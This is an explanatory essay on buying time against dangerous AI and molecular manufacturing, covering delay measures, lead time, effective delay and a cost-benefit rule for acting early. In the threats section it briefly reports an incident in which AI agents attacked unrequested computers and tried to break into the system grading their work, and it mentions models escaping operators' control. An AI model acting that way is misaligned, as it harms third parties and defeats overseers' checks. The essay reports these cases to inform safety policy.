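# Buying time against dangerous AI or nanotechnology: the available measures and why early action may cost less

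## What it means to buy time against a dangerous technology

Buying time against a technology means delaying a dangerous capability and using the extra time to develop safeguards. Most people who propose this want to slow the technology down, not prevent it permanently, because they fear it will arrive before anyone knows how to control it or defend against it.

Any action meant to buy time against a dangerous technology is a delay measure. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists about ten kinds for AI alone. Researchers can refuse certain projects, funders can move their money elsewhere, and governments can limit the production and sale of chips. Journals can confirm a result without releasing its details, much as the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. A treaty or a military strike also counts if its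 purpose is to gain time. In a 2022 essay that uses the phrase "buying time", Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez include even a persuasive research paper, because it may convince an AI company to slow down.

### Two threats

Advanced AI could become dangerous in two connected ways. Models that act on their own may escape their operators' control. Models that do AI research may also lead to stronger models so quickly that nobody can check one generation before the next appears, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries about both. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving two other companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. No one was hurt, but Amodei fears that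 within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

The other threat is molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology for building products by placing molecules with atomic precision. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes its central device, the assembler, as a machine that could build a large range of structures from a detailed design, feedstock chemicals and energy. Someone might use an assembler to build a replicator, a machine that copies itself from materials around it. The engineer Eric Drexler made this idea famous. A destructive replicator loose in the natural environment could ruin the biosphere. States might also use the technology to make new weapons, and race one another to do so.

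Nobody has built a general assembler or a replicator, so a measure to delay molecular manufacturing today could act only on research that might lead to one. AI, by contrast, is advancing fast, partly because AI itself now speeds up the research. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given date), spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The factor of two is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the basis for it, because Anthropic redacted most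 of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even so, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If the acceleration compounds, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI well beyond the best human experts, within a year.

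### Lead time, and a lead over a rival

What a delay measure can achieve depends partly on its lead time, which is the time between its start and the date the danger would arrive without it. That date has to be forecast, and two careful forecasts can differ by a year and a half. Suppose a rule comes into force in January 2027 and the danger comes with AI that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has a median date of July 2027 for such AI, which would give the rule a lead time of six months. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) builds a variant of the same forecast and gets February 2029, which would give it about two years. Most of the difference comes from one assumption, how fast AI gets better at judging whether a research result has real value outside the experiment. With the AI Futures Project's faster rate,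 ronbodkin's model gives June 2027.

A lead over a rival is a different quantity, the number of months one company or country is ahead of the next. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and that their advantage over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. These figures don't measure how far off the danger is, since a company could be three months ahead of its nearest competitor whether the danger is ten years or ten weeks away.

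An emergency is the period in which the dangerous capability exists, or is so close that only measures with immediate effect can still delay it. In Bostrom's hypothetical case for nanotechnology, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers of their own, so a five-year negotiation would be useless. Some people already plan for AI almost as if it were such an emergency. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence, without any slowdown, at perhaps early 2028, and urges most people in non-technical safety work to switch to efforts that could achieve a pause or aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months.

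### Prevention, delay, order and preparation

People who want to restrain a technology may want quite different things, and the differences easily get lost.

Bostrom thought it probably impossible to stop everyone from ever building a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He held that a ban would be especially hard to enforce fully when builders need no rare materials or large plants. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does only a little harm, but a single breach could be fatal with replicators that spread in the wild. Grace is less fatalistic about commercial pressure and points to human cloning and the genetic manipulation of humans, which countries have barely pursued despite their likely value. These cases are evidence that restraint can last for decades, but they are weaker evidence about a technology if a single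 defector could cause disaster by building it.

Buying time against a dangerous technology means delaying it while accepting that it will come. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Amodei favours pacing, which means deliberately controlling when companies develop models above a given capability, without necessarily stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but considers a slowdown necessary. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the pause to negotiate an international slowdown.

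Bostrom's own answer to leaky bans was to change the order in which technologies arrive. He called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it, and vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors developed before biological weapons. On this view, progress that helps attack and defence equally is neutral unless responsible countries make it first and so widen their advantage.

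Under this principle, it can make sense to hurry a technology that is itself dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Someone who accepts this argument may still want both technologies to come later, because it concerns only their order.

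Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *Differential technological development* reproduces, that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funders can affect all of these. He is answering the common objection that steering is pointless because every feasible technology gets built in the end. Changing the order in which technologies arrive doesn't require anyone to delay anything. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) give the example of advancing low-emission technology, which reduces the harm from climate change, and they propose managing the timing of synthetic biology and AI in a similar way. A measure that slows every technology equally, by contrast, gains calendar time but leaves the order unchanged.

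Preparing to slow a technology later does not slow it now, so it buys no time by itself. It can, however, shorten the interval between a decision to slow down and when the slowdown takes effect, which is most useful when little lead time remains. In August 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they asked for mechanisms, not a change of pace now.

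### What the time is for

Amodei writes that early proposals to pause AI, in 2023, failed over the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so Amodei compares studying their alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that worry people, and researchers can study those faults directly.

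The time gained can be used for safety research. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its stated reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it. The time can also be used to build defences. Bostrom imagines a nanotechnological "immune system" against replicators and supposes that it would be much harder to build than the replicators, in which case the defenders need a head start. Institutions also take time to develop. Amodei wants outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, and time for the public to deliberate on how society should use AI. States need time to reach agreements and work out how to verify them.

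A key disagreement is how much time is needed. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, because in his view researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

Nobody in this dispute values a delay that goes unused. If a government holds up a technology for a year and no one works on safeguards, the technology arrives no safer, and people have waited a year longer for its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before a cure existed, does not treat that harm as small. A badly designed measure can also block the work that the delay was meant to allow. A ban on all experiments with frontier models would hold back the companies that build them, but also the safety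 researchers who need those models for their work.

### Nominal and effective delay

Delaying a project by a month may not delay the danger by a month. The nominal delay is how long a measure holds up the activity it targets, and the effective delay is how much later the dangerous capability arrives. Two recent analyses estimate the effective delay for two measures that Anthropic has adopted or proposed: the six-week postponement of pretraining, and a waiting period during which a company may not use a significantly stronger new model to improve its later models. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, and Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on superintelligence, while Lifland gives medians for earlier milestones.

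| Measure | What arrives later | Effective delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
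| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week wait delays progress by only 2–3 days because it holds up only the training run. Researchers keep finding better methods, which the run can use when it begins. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids blocking training partly because doing so creates an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that allows a sudden jump later. Lifland suspects that 2–3 days is a slight underestimate.

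A waiting period can delay progress by more than its nominal length, because it applies again to each new model and the losses compound. Suppose, as a toy calculation, that research speed is proportional to the strength of the best model in use, and that without any rule this strength doubles every six months, or about 183 days. Under a 60-day wait, researchers always work with a model at least 60 days old. The daily growth rate then falls from *k* to the *r* that solves *r* = *k*·e^(−60*r*), and each doubling takes about 220 days. After three doublings, progress is between three and four months behind. The loss is no larger because, as Gould and Bostock point out, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

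Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland says the uncertainty is high, and he generously assumes that the 60–90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Even with those assumptions, the time gained is far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, and Gould and Bostock reach the same conclusion.

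Competition can shorten the delay further, because the danger arrives when the first developer builds the technology. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for six months while its rival continues at the same speed, the pause delays the danger by at most three months and leaves the rival ahead. The same applies to countries. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, but the US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that such a long delay probably requires an agreement between the two.

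## The argument that early delay costs less

People who want to slow a dangerous technology often want to start soon, because they expect the same delay to cost more later. The argument behind this has five premises, and the first three are about cost:

1. What people would have to stop keeps growing.
2. Cheap measures are slow to work, so fewer of them remain usable as lead time shrinks.
3. Measures that work at once do heavy damage to the economy, liberty or peace.

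If all three hold, the least anyone can pay for a given delay rises as lead time falls. It doesn't follow that anyone should act early, since the time might go unused or the threat might never have been real. To get from "early delay is cheaper" to "act early", the argument needs two further premises:

4. A month of delay gained early is worth about as much as a month gained late.
5. People can recognise the threat early, while the cheap measures still have time to work.

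### Why the price would rise

David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in *Stop AI Now* (2026) that stopping AI gets "harder and harder every day". AI companies get richer, more chips and data centres come into use, and more of society's infrastructure depends on AI. A later stop would therefore involve shutting down more, and more people would lose something as a result.

Growth can also change which measures would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that concentrates on training, which for a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, inspectors would also have to control inference, the running of trained models, which is more invasive. Better algorithms also keep cutting the computation needed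 to reach a given capability, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate the paper uses. If that continued, inspectors who now need to watch only data centres would eventually have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong to try. In their account, growth makes late measures more damaging to liberty as well as more expensive.

Premise 2 is that the cheap measures are among the slow ones, and the reasons for this are mundane. Krueger writes that after a decision to stop AI, the US government has to start negotiating, the US and China have to agree on how to stop, and the rest of the world has to join. He thinks this will quite likely take a lot of time. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point about protective work inside companies, where information security is inadequate and "won't be a quick fix". The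 premise is compatible with some measures being both slow and expensive, as a treaty may well be, but a single cheap measure that worked immediately would refute it.

*Defending Planet Earth* (National Research Council, 2010) sorts defences against asteroids by how much warning they need. A spacecraft can fly beside an asteroid and slowly pull it off course with its own gravity, but this usually needs decades of warning and suits fewer than a tenth of medium-sized threats. Ramming the asteroid with a massive spacecraft needs years to decades of warning, as does a nuclear explosion close to it, which the Council's committee reserves for large asteroids and for medium-sized ones found late. When the warning is very short, only civil defence (shelter and evacuation) is possible. The committee is confident that a smaller action is enough when warning comes earlier, but very unsure how much smaller.

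An asteroid doesn't grow while people wait, so this list of options shrinks even without premise 1. The last option, evacuation, saves lives but leaves the asteroid on course. There may likewise be no way to delay a dangerous technology at a late stage, but anyone who says that a late delay will be very expensive assumes that some measure could still achieve it.

### An example with invented numbers

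In this invented example, four measures would each delay a dangerous technology by one year. A new research norm costs 1 unit and needs eight years to take effect. Equipment controls cost 10 and need three years, a licensing system costs 100 and needs six months, and a forced shutdown costs 1,000 and works immediately. A government that wants the delay picks the cheapest measure that can take effect before the danger arrives.

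The last column of the table adds growth, on the assumption that the shutdown costs 1,000 units when the danger is eight years away and that this cost then doubles every year.

| Lead time left | Cheapest usable measure | Least cost, fixed prices | Least cost, shutdown price doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years or more | Research norm | 1 | 1 |
| 3 years to just under 8 | Controls on equipment | 10 | 10 |
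| 6 months to just under 3 years | Licensing system | 100 | 100 |
| Under 6 months | Forced shutdown | 1,000 | about 181,000, rising to 256,000 |

With fixed prices, the lowest cost stays level for years as lead time shrinks, then jumps tenfold. A government can wait from seven years before the danger to four without paying more, but if it misses the three-year mark by a week, it pays 100 instead of 10. Premises 2 and 3 alone therefore imply that delay raises the cost only when it passes a deadline.

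The doubling affects only the bottom row, because only the shutdown is getting more expensive. With *y* years left, the shutdown costs 1,000 × 2^(8 − *y*), so missing the six-month deadline now multiplies the cost by about 1,800 instead of 10. If the other three measures also doubled in cost each year, every year of waiting would add to the cost, even when no deadline passed.

A real government would not know exactly when the cost of delay will step up, because forecasts of the danger differ. Suppose a government thinks the danger is equally likely to be 5 or 3.5 years away. In either case, a year of delay costs 10 units if the government acts today. If it waits a year, the danger will be 4 or 2.5 years away, and the same delay will cost at least 10 or 100 units, an average of 55. Uncertainty about the date is therefore a reason to act before the deadline implied by the best single forecast.

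### When acting early pays

The example assumed that the threat was real and that each measure would work. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *q* the probability that the early measure works, *E* the cost of the early measure, and *L* the cost of the late one. Suppose that waiting reveals whether the threat is real in time to use the late measure, and that the late measure always works.

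A government that waits pays *L* only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is *pL*. A government that acts early pays *E* whatever happens. With probability *p*(1 − *q*) the threat is real and the early measure fails, and then it has to pay *L* as well. Acting early is cheaper when

*E* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*

and subtracting the second term from both sides gives the break-even rule:

*E* < *p* × *q* × *L*

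Suppose the early controls on equipment cost 10 units and the late shutdown costs 1,000 (*L*). If the threat has a 10% chance of being real (*p*) and the controls have a 50% chance of working (*q*), *p* × *q* × *L* is 50, which is more than the controls cost. Acting early therefore has a lower expected cost, at 60 units against 100 for waiting.

If the chance that the threat is real drops to 2%, and the chance that the controls work drops to 25%, the right-hand side falls to 5, which is less than the controls' cost of 10. Acting early then costs 25 on average, and waiting costs 20. If the shutdown cost twice as much, the two options would break even. With eight years left and the same probabilities, the research norm would still be worth its cost of 1 unit, so a government that rejects one early measure needn't reject them all.

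Weather forecasters have long used a simpler rule of the same kind, which is to prepare whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on ensemble weather forecasting, cites Thompson (1952) for it. The rule above reduces to this simpler one if the early measure is certain to work.

*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action at a later time. The formula uses the same probabilities for both times, so it counts what a person loses by waiting but not what they might learn. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) accounts for that learning. A user can act on today's forecast or wait for another that will probably be better, and the right choice depends partly on how the forecast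 probability is likely to change. On temperature forecasts, this method led to better decisions than three simpler ones. But weather forecasters can check thousands of old forecasts to see how much a day's wait improves them, and nobody has a comparable record for the arrival of superintelligence.

The result of the break-even rule depends heavily on when the government learns whether the threat is real. Suppose that, in the first case, it learns this a year before the danger instead of at the last moment. It can then use the licensing system, so the late cost is 100 and *p* × *q* × *L* is only 5. Waiting becomes the better choice, even though the threat and the early measure are unchanged.

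The warning might also come too late for any measure to work. Let *r* be the probability that it comes in time and *D* the cost of the catastrophe. The late cost *L* in the rule then becomes *rL* + (1 − *r*)*D*. In the second case, where waiting was better, suppose the warning has a 10% chance of coming too late and the catastrophe would cost 100,000 units. The expected late cost is then 900 + 10,000, or 10,900. Multiplying this by *p* and *q* gives 54.5, so the early controls are now well worth their cost of 10.

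In the rule, Premise 4 sets how much a month of early delay is worth relative to a month of late delay. If an early month is worth only a fifth of a late one, a government needs five years of early delay to match one year of late delay. If the cost rises in proportion, the controls in the first case cost 50 instead of 10, which is the break-even point.

### How the argument has developed for AI

Writers on AI have mostly made only parts of this argument. Grace's 2022 essay provides much of the support for it but doesn't conclude that early delay costs less. Grace was arguing against dismissing any slowdown as futile or extreme. Some people object that huge efforts might gain only a couple of years. Grace replies that even one year is eight billion person-years, of which only a tiny part has to be useful. Relations between countries can change in that time, and so can public opinion, which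 moved very quickly in February 2020. A shift in public opinion may then make further years of delay possible.

Besides human cloning, Grace's examples of valuable technologies that people have held back include vaccines against strep A. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Grace also argues that regulators don't need to design rules well to slow a technology, since badly designed rules slow things down all the time. If that is right, premise 5 is easier to satisfy, because a blunt measure can work before anyone knows exactly which kind of AI is dangerous. But a blunt measure also delays harmless work. That loss should be counted against the measure, and the strep A ban suggests it can be large.

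A common worry is that early restraint costs a country its position, because rivals will carry on. Grace examines this with a small game between two players. Building the technology costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. There is also a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player 10. The expected results, for the first player and then the second, are:

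| | Second player builds | Second player refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| First player refrains | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. A player who refrains from building loses a lot if its rival builds and nothing if its rival also refrains, so how much a player gives up by adopting an early measure depends heavily on whether it can trust the other side to match it. If the chance of destruction were much smaller, each player would want to build whatever the other did, and if it were much larger, neither would. Grace made up the payoffs and uses the game only to show that a race isn't the obvious description of the situation.

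The essay also gives an argument against premise 4. If the "slowing budget" is limited, and safety research goes better with more advanced AI to study, it may be wiser to use the budget later. Grace knew of no decisive analysis and thought the question could go either way.

In 2023 the discussion turned to preparation. Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) held that nobody could yet monitor or enforce an immediate temporary pause, and conceded that acting too soon does harm. But Manheim argued that people who disagree about whether there is a fire can still install a sprinkler system, and that if they wait until they agree about the risks, they will be too late to respond. He wanted governments to build the capacity to monitor AI and to settle their legal powers. He also wanted every country to immediately pass a law banning, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading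 model) unless an international body had reviewed it. Rob Bensinger agreed in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), and expected people to have very little time to make smarter-than-human AI safe once it exists.

A sprinkler system takes a long time to install but works at once when it is needed. In the break-even rule, money spent on it lowers *L*, the cost of acting late. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it also weakens the case for slowing the technology early, which rests mainly on late measures being expensive.

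More recent writers argue directly that waiting makes a pause harder. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, replies to people who would let AI reach human level and pause there. Dickens argues that AI that can do most jobs would be enormously profitable, so companies would lobby hard against a pause. AI that speeds up safety research would also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because capabilities are easier to measure. And if one person in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would find secret research much harder to catch. These reasons are plausible, but Dickens gives no figures, so they don't show whether a pause at human level would be twice as hard as a pause today or a thousand times as hard.

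In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates, for an example, how the cost of monitoring a pause between two rival countries rises over time. The second country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the sooner a country that cheats catches up. After two years it would need only 5.74 months. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so it must pay for closer monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the agreement is no longer sustainable because monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the first day.

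These months come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts, but the mechanism is a precise version of premise 1. However, it doesn't clearly favour an early start, because the clock in Gan's model starts when the pause does. Countries that paused long before the danger could see their agreement fail before they needed it most.

### Acting without recognising the threat

Several of these writers reject premise 5 but still want early action. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when AI models will develop dangerous capabilities, and conclude that limits should be conservative. Krueger borrows the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's image of driving into fog that may hide a cliff. To stop at the last moment, people would have to know where the edge is, brake before it, and make sure nobody disables the brakes in the meantime. In a post, *AI pause: the case for ASAP*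 (2026), Grace adds that braking takes a while, and that by the time people are confident current models are dangerous, it will be very late to start.

This version of the argument assumes that people may not recognise the threat in time, rather than that they can recognise it early. In the calculation with *r* and *D* above, a 10% chance of a late warning was enough to reverse the decision. That result depends on how large *D* is, so people should be careful with it. If the imagined catastrophe is bad enough, the same calculation will justify an early measure against almost any threat, however unlikely. So even someone who doesn't assume that the danger can be recognised precisely still needs evidence that *p* isn't negligible. For AI they can point to the faults of existing models, but for a technology that nobody has built, the evidence is necessarily more indirect.

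### The political part of the cost

The cost of a measure includes damage, such as lost output or a war, and the political effort of overcoming opponents. An emergency might make that effort much smaller. Dickens wants a pause as soon as possible but admits that job losses might create enough political will to outweigh the money to be made by continuing. A commenter on Grace's 2026 post thinks that after a warning shot (an alarming incident short of catastrophe), the US government could just tell the big American companies to stop. In the commenter's view, this would achieve perhaps 80% of a proper pause, and officials could work out the details later.

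This objection counts against premise 3, because a measure that works immediately would cost less in an emergency than it appears to today. It also counts against premise 2, to the extent that low-cost measures are slow only because politicians aren't yet convinced. It doesn't affect premise 1, because the number of data centres keeps growing regardless of what voters think of them.

Invented figures show how much the objection could matter. In the first case, the controls cost 10 and were worth up to 50. Suppose that 700 of the shutdown's 1,000 units are political, and that an emergency removes all 700. The other 300 are damage, which public support doesn't reduce, since a strike on a foreign data centre risks the same war whether or not it is popular at home. The late cost is then 300 and the controls are worth up to 15, so acting early is still better, but not by much. If getting the controls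 through a legislature that sees no emergency takes another 10 units of political effort, the early cost rises to 20 and waiting is better.

Other commenters on the post doubted that governments would act so quickly. One expected events to follow the usual course of a long campaign for support, a failed first round of negotiations, a second round, and then an agreement that takes effect two years later. Another pointed out that an emergency stop may come after the dangerous capability already exists. Scher and colleagues try to make early action politically easier by staging their treaty, starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding the restrictive parts as political will grows.

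An early measure may make a later one politically easier or harder. Grace thinks a pause now would make another much easier, since many people withhold support only because they believe a pause is impossible. Some commenters weren't persuaded. One noted that Covid restrictions left behind an opposition that has since had years to organise. Another feared that a pause would discredit the idea if it achieved little or let China catch up. This commenter put the odds at about 50-50 that an early pause would make a later one more likely rather than less.

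## What grows while a technology goes unrestrained

The argument's first premise is that what people would have to stop keeps growing, which makes it harder to stop later. Researchers' estimates of the effect of delay differ widely between epidemics and climate change. Waiting a week can make an epidemic several times larger, while waiting a decade adds about two-fifths to the cost of meeting a climate target. We can therefore infer little about how much early action would help with AI from the fact that it helps in other fields.

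### Epidemics

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University simulated how COVID-19 would have spread in the United States if people had responded earlier in 2020. In their model, which covers 3,142 counties, infected people become contagious after a few days, and commuters and other travellers carry the virus between counties. The researchers fitted the transmission rates to the cases and deaths that counties reported between 21 February and 3 May. They then simulated the outbreak with the sequence of rates from 15 March onward moved up to start on 8 March or 1 March.

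Columbia University's *COVID-19 Projections* estimates that starting COVID-19 measures one week earlier would have avoided 32,335 deaths by 3 May, or 49% of those reported, and starting two weeks earlier would have avoided 91%. In the New York area, the figures are 78% and 97%. In the model of England in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, each week of delay multiplied confirmed cases by almost four: by 1 June there were 158,339 with the actual dates, 40,947 with measures one week earlier, and 10,494 with measures two weeks earlier.

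These simulations count cases and deaths up to a fixed date, so they can't separate deaths prevented from deaths postponed. The US simulation also shifts everything that lowered transmission a week earlier, including the caution of people who stayed at home before they were told to. Johns Hopkins' review *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* criticises it for combining these measures and adds that the results apply mainly to dense metropolitan areas. The 49% is therefore the effect of a whole society reacting a week sooner, which is more than a government can order. Pei and colleagues call their assumptions idealised, partly because people may comply less when they don't yet see much risk.

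Other research finds much smaller effects. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the date of an order, treated as a continuous variable, changed the time to the epidemic's peak by only about a day, although the regions that acted latest did clearly worse. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns cut COVID deaths by just over 3% on average, and concludes that a difference of one week could not have halved them. These results are consistent with exponential growth, but they cast doubt on how much of it a legal order can prevent.

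The simulations show how the results of the same measure change with timing. The argument for early delay depends instead on how the burden of achieving the same result changes with timing, and the COVID evidence on that is thinner. The UK government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown a week later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that if restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. According to the chair's statement on the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the UK's four governments had no choice but to impose the lockdown by then, but only because of their own earlier acts and omissions. This would be a direct example of premise 1, though the Inquiry says only that earlier restrictions "might" have had this effect.

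### Climate change

Climate economists estimate how much delay adds to the cost of reaching a given target. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014) reviewed 16 studies containing 106 pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair reach the same climate target, usually a limit on the concentration of greenhouse gases, but one starts later. In the 58 pairs the Council used for its main estimate, each decade of delay added about 41% to the cost of cutting emissions. The increase is linear, so two decades add about 82%.

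Delay raises the cost because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. A later policy starts from a higher concentration and has to cut emissions faster, and by then companies have built more power stations and factories that are expensive to replace. Waiting also lowers some costs, because clean energy gets cheaper as technology improves. Most of the models include this effect and still show that waiting costs more, although a few of the comparisons show a saving.

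The cost of delay varies widely around the average, depending on how strict the target is. For the loosest limits, above 600 parts per million, a decade of delay adds about 24%. For a strict limit of 450 parts per million, the Council cites Luderer and colleagues (2012), who found that starting in 2020 instead of 2010 raised costs by between 50% and 700%, depending on the model, and that starting in 2030 made the target infeasible. The Council's main estimate leaves out infeasible cases and any in which delay made the policy more than five times as expensive, so it is probably too low for strict targets.

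Later estimates vary just as widely. Quartz's *Waiting 10 years to start eliminating emissions will cost the US* reports an estimate that a US transition to clean energy would cost about $8 trillion if it began in 2030, against $4.5 trillion if it began at once. In DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and economy, starting to cut emissions in 2020 instead of 1980 raises the discounted global cost of keeping warming to 2°C by only about 20%, but doubles that of keeping it to 1.5°C.

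Delay therefore becomes expensive when the target is strict and past growth has brought the technology close to the limit. A government that wants to stop AI just short of a capability months away has a strict target, while one worried about a capability decades away has a loose target and can wait a few years at little extra cost.

### Why a technology is not a virus

Unlike a virus, a technology grows because people invest in it, and investors look ahead. The Council of Economic Advisers argues that a climate policy adopted now discourages companies from building polluting plants that they would later have to close. A credible future limit on AI might likewise discourage the building of some data centres years before it applied, which would make early announcements unusually cheap and effective. The limit might also make developers hurry to finish before the deadline.

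Growth that depends on investment can also stop for lack of money, unlike the spread of an epidemic in its first weeks. If AI products earned less than investors expect, construction would slow without any delay measure, and a government that had waited would have saved the cost of one.

In one respect, a technology is harder to contain than an epidemic. Strict controls can reduce an epidemic to a handful of cases, but they can't make researchers forget a published method. Knowledge accumulates like carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, so a later measure has more of it to deal with.

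The comparison with a virus is more accurate when a technology helps produce more of itself. A replicator loose in the wild would grow much as a virus does. AI partly drives its own growth, since its revenue pays for more chips and AI models do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors.

### Spending, chips and developers

The evidence for AI is less direct than for climate. It is mostly growth rates for the things a delay measure would have to stop, and the cost of stopping them may not rise at the same rate.

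Investment in AI is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2026 rate is close to $40 billion a year, roughly 90 times the 2023 figure. A complete six-month shutdown would have idled a little over $200 million worth of Anthropic's compute in 2023 and would idle about $20 billion worth now. A pause only in training new models would idle less, because the company also uses its compute to serve customers.

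The world's AI computing capacity grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If that continues, inspectors who start two years from now will face almost seven times as much capacity as today, and those who start in three years almost 18 times as much. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed, grew 4.6-fold in a year. A limit based only on raw speed would therefore miss much of the growth.

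Inspection costs probably grow more slowly than capacity, since they depend more on the number of sites and owners than on the number of chips. A data centre with ten times as many chips doesn't need ten times as many inspectors. But the value of what a shutdown would idle rises roughly with the amount of equipment.

It is harder to show that the number of capable developers is growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts six companies in the top tier of Arena, which ranks models by having people choose between two models' answers, as of March 2026. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and xAI, Google and OpenAI followed, with all four within 25 points of one another. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek came next, with DeepSeek at 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic would win about 53% of votes against OpenAI and 61% against DeepSeek. If any one of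 these companies paused, others would therefore be close behind. But the ranking measures which answers people prefer, which is weak evidence about who could build a dangerous model.

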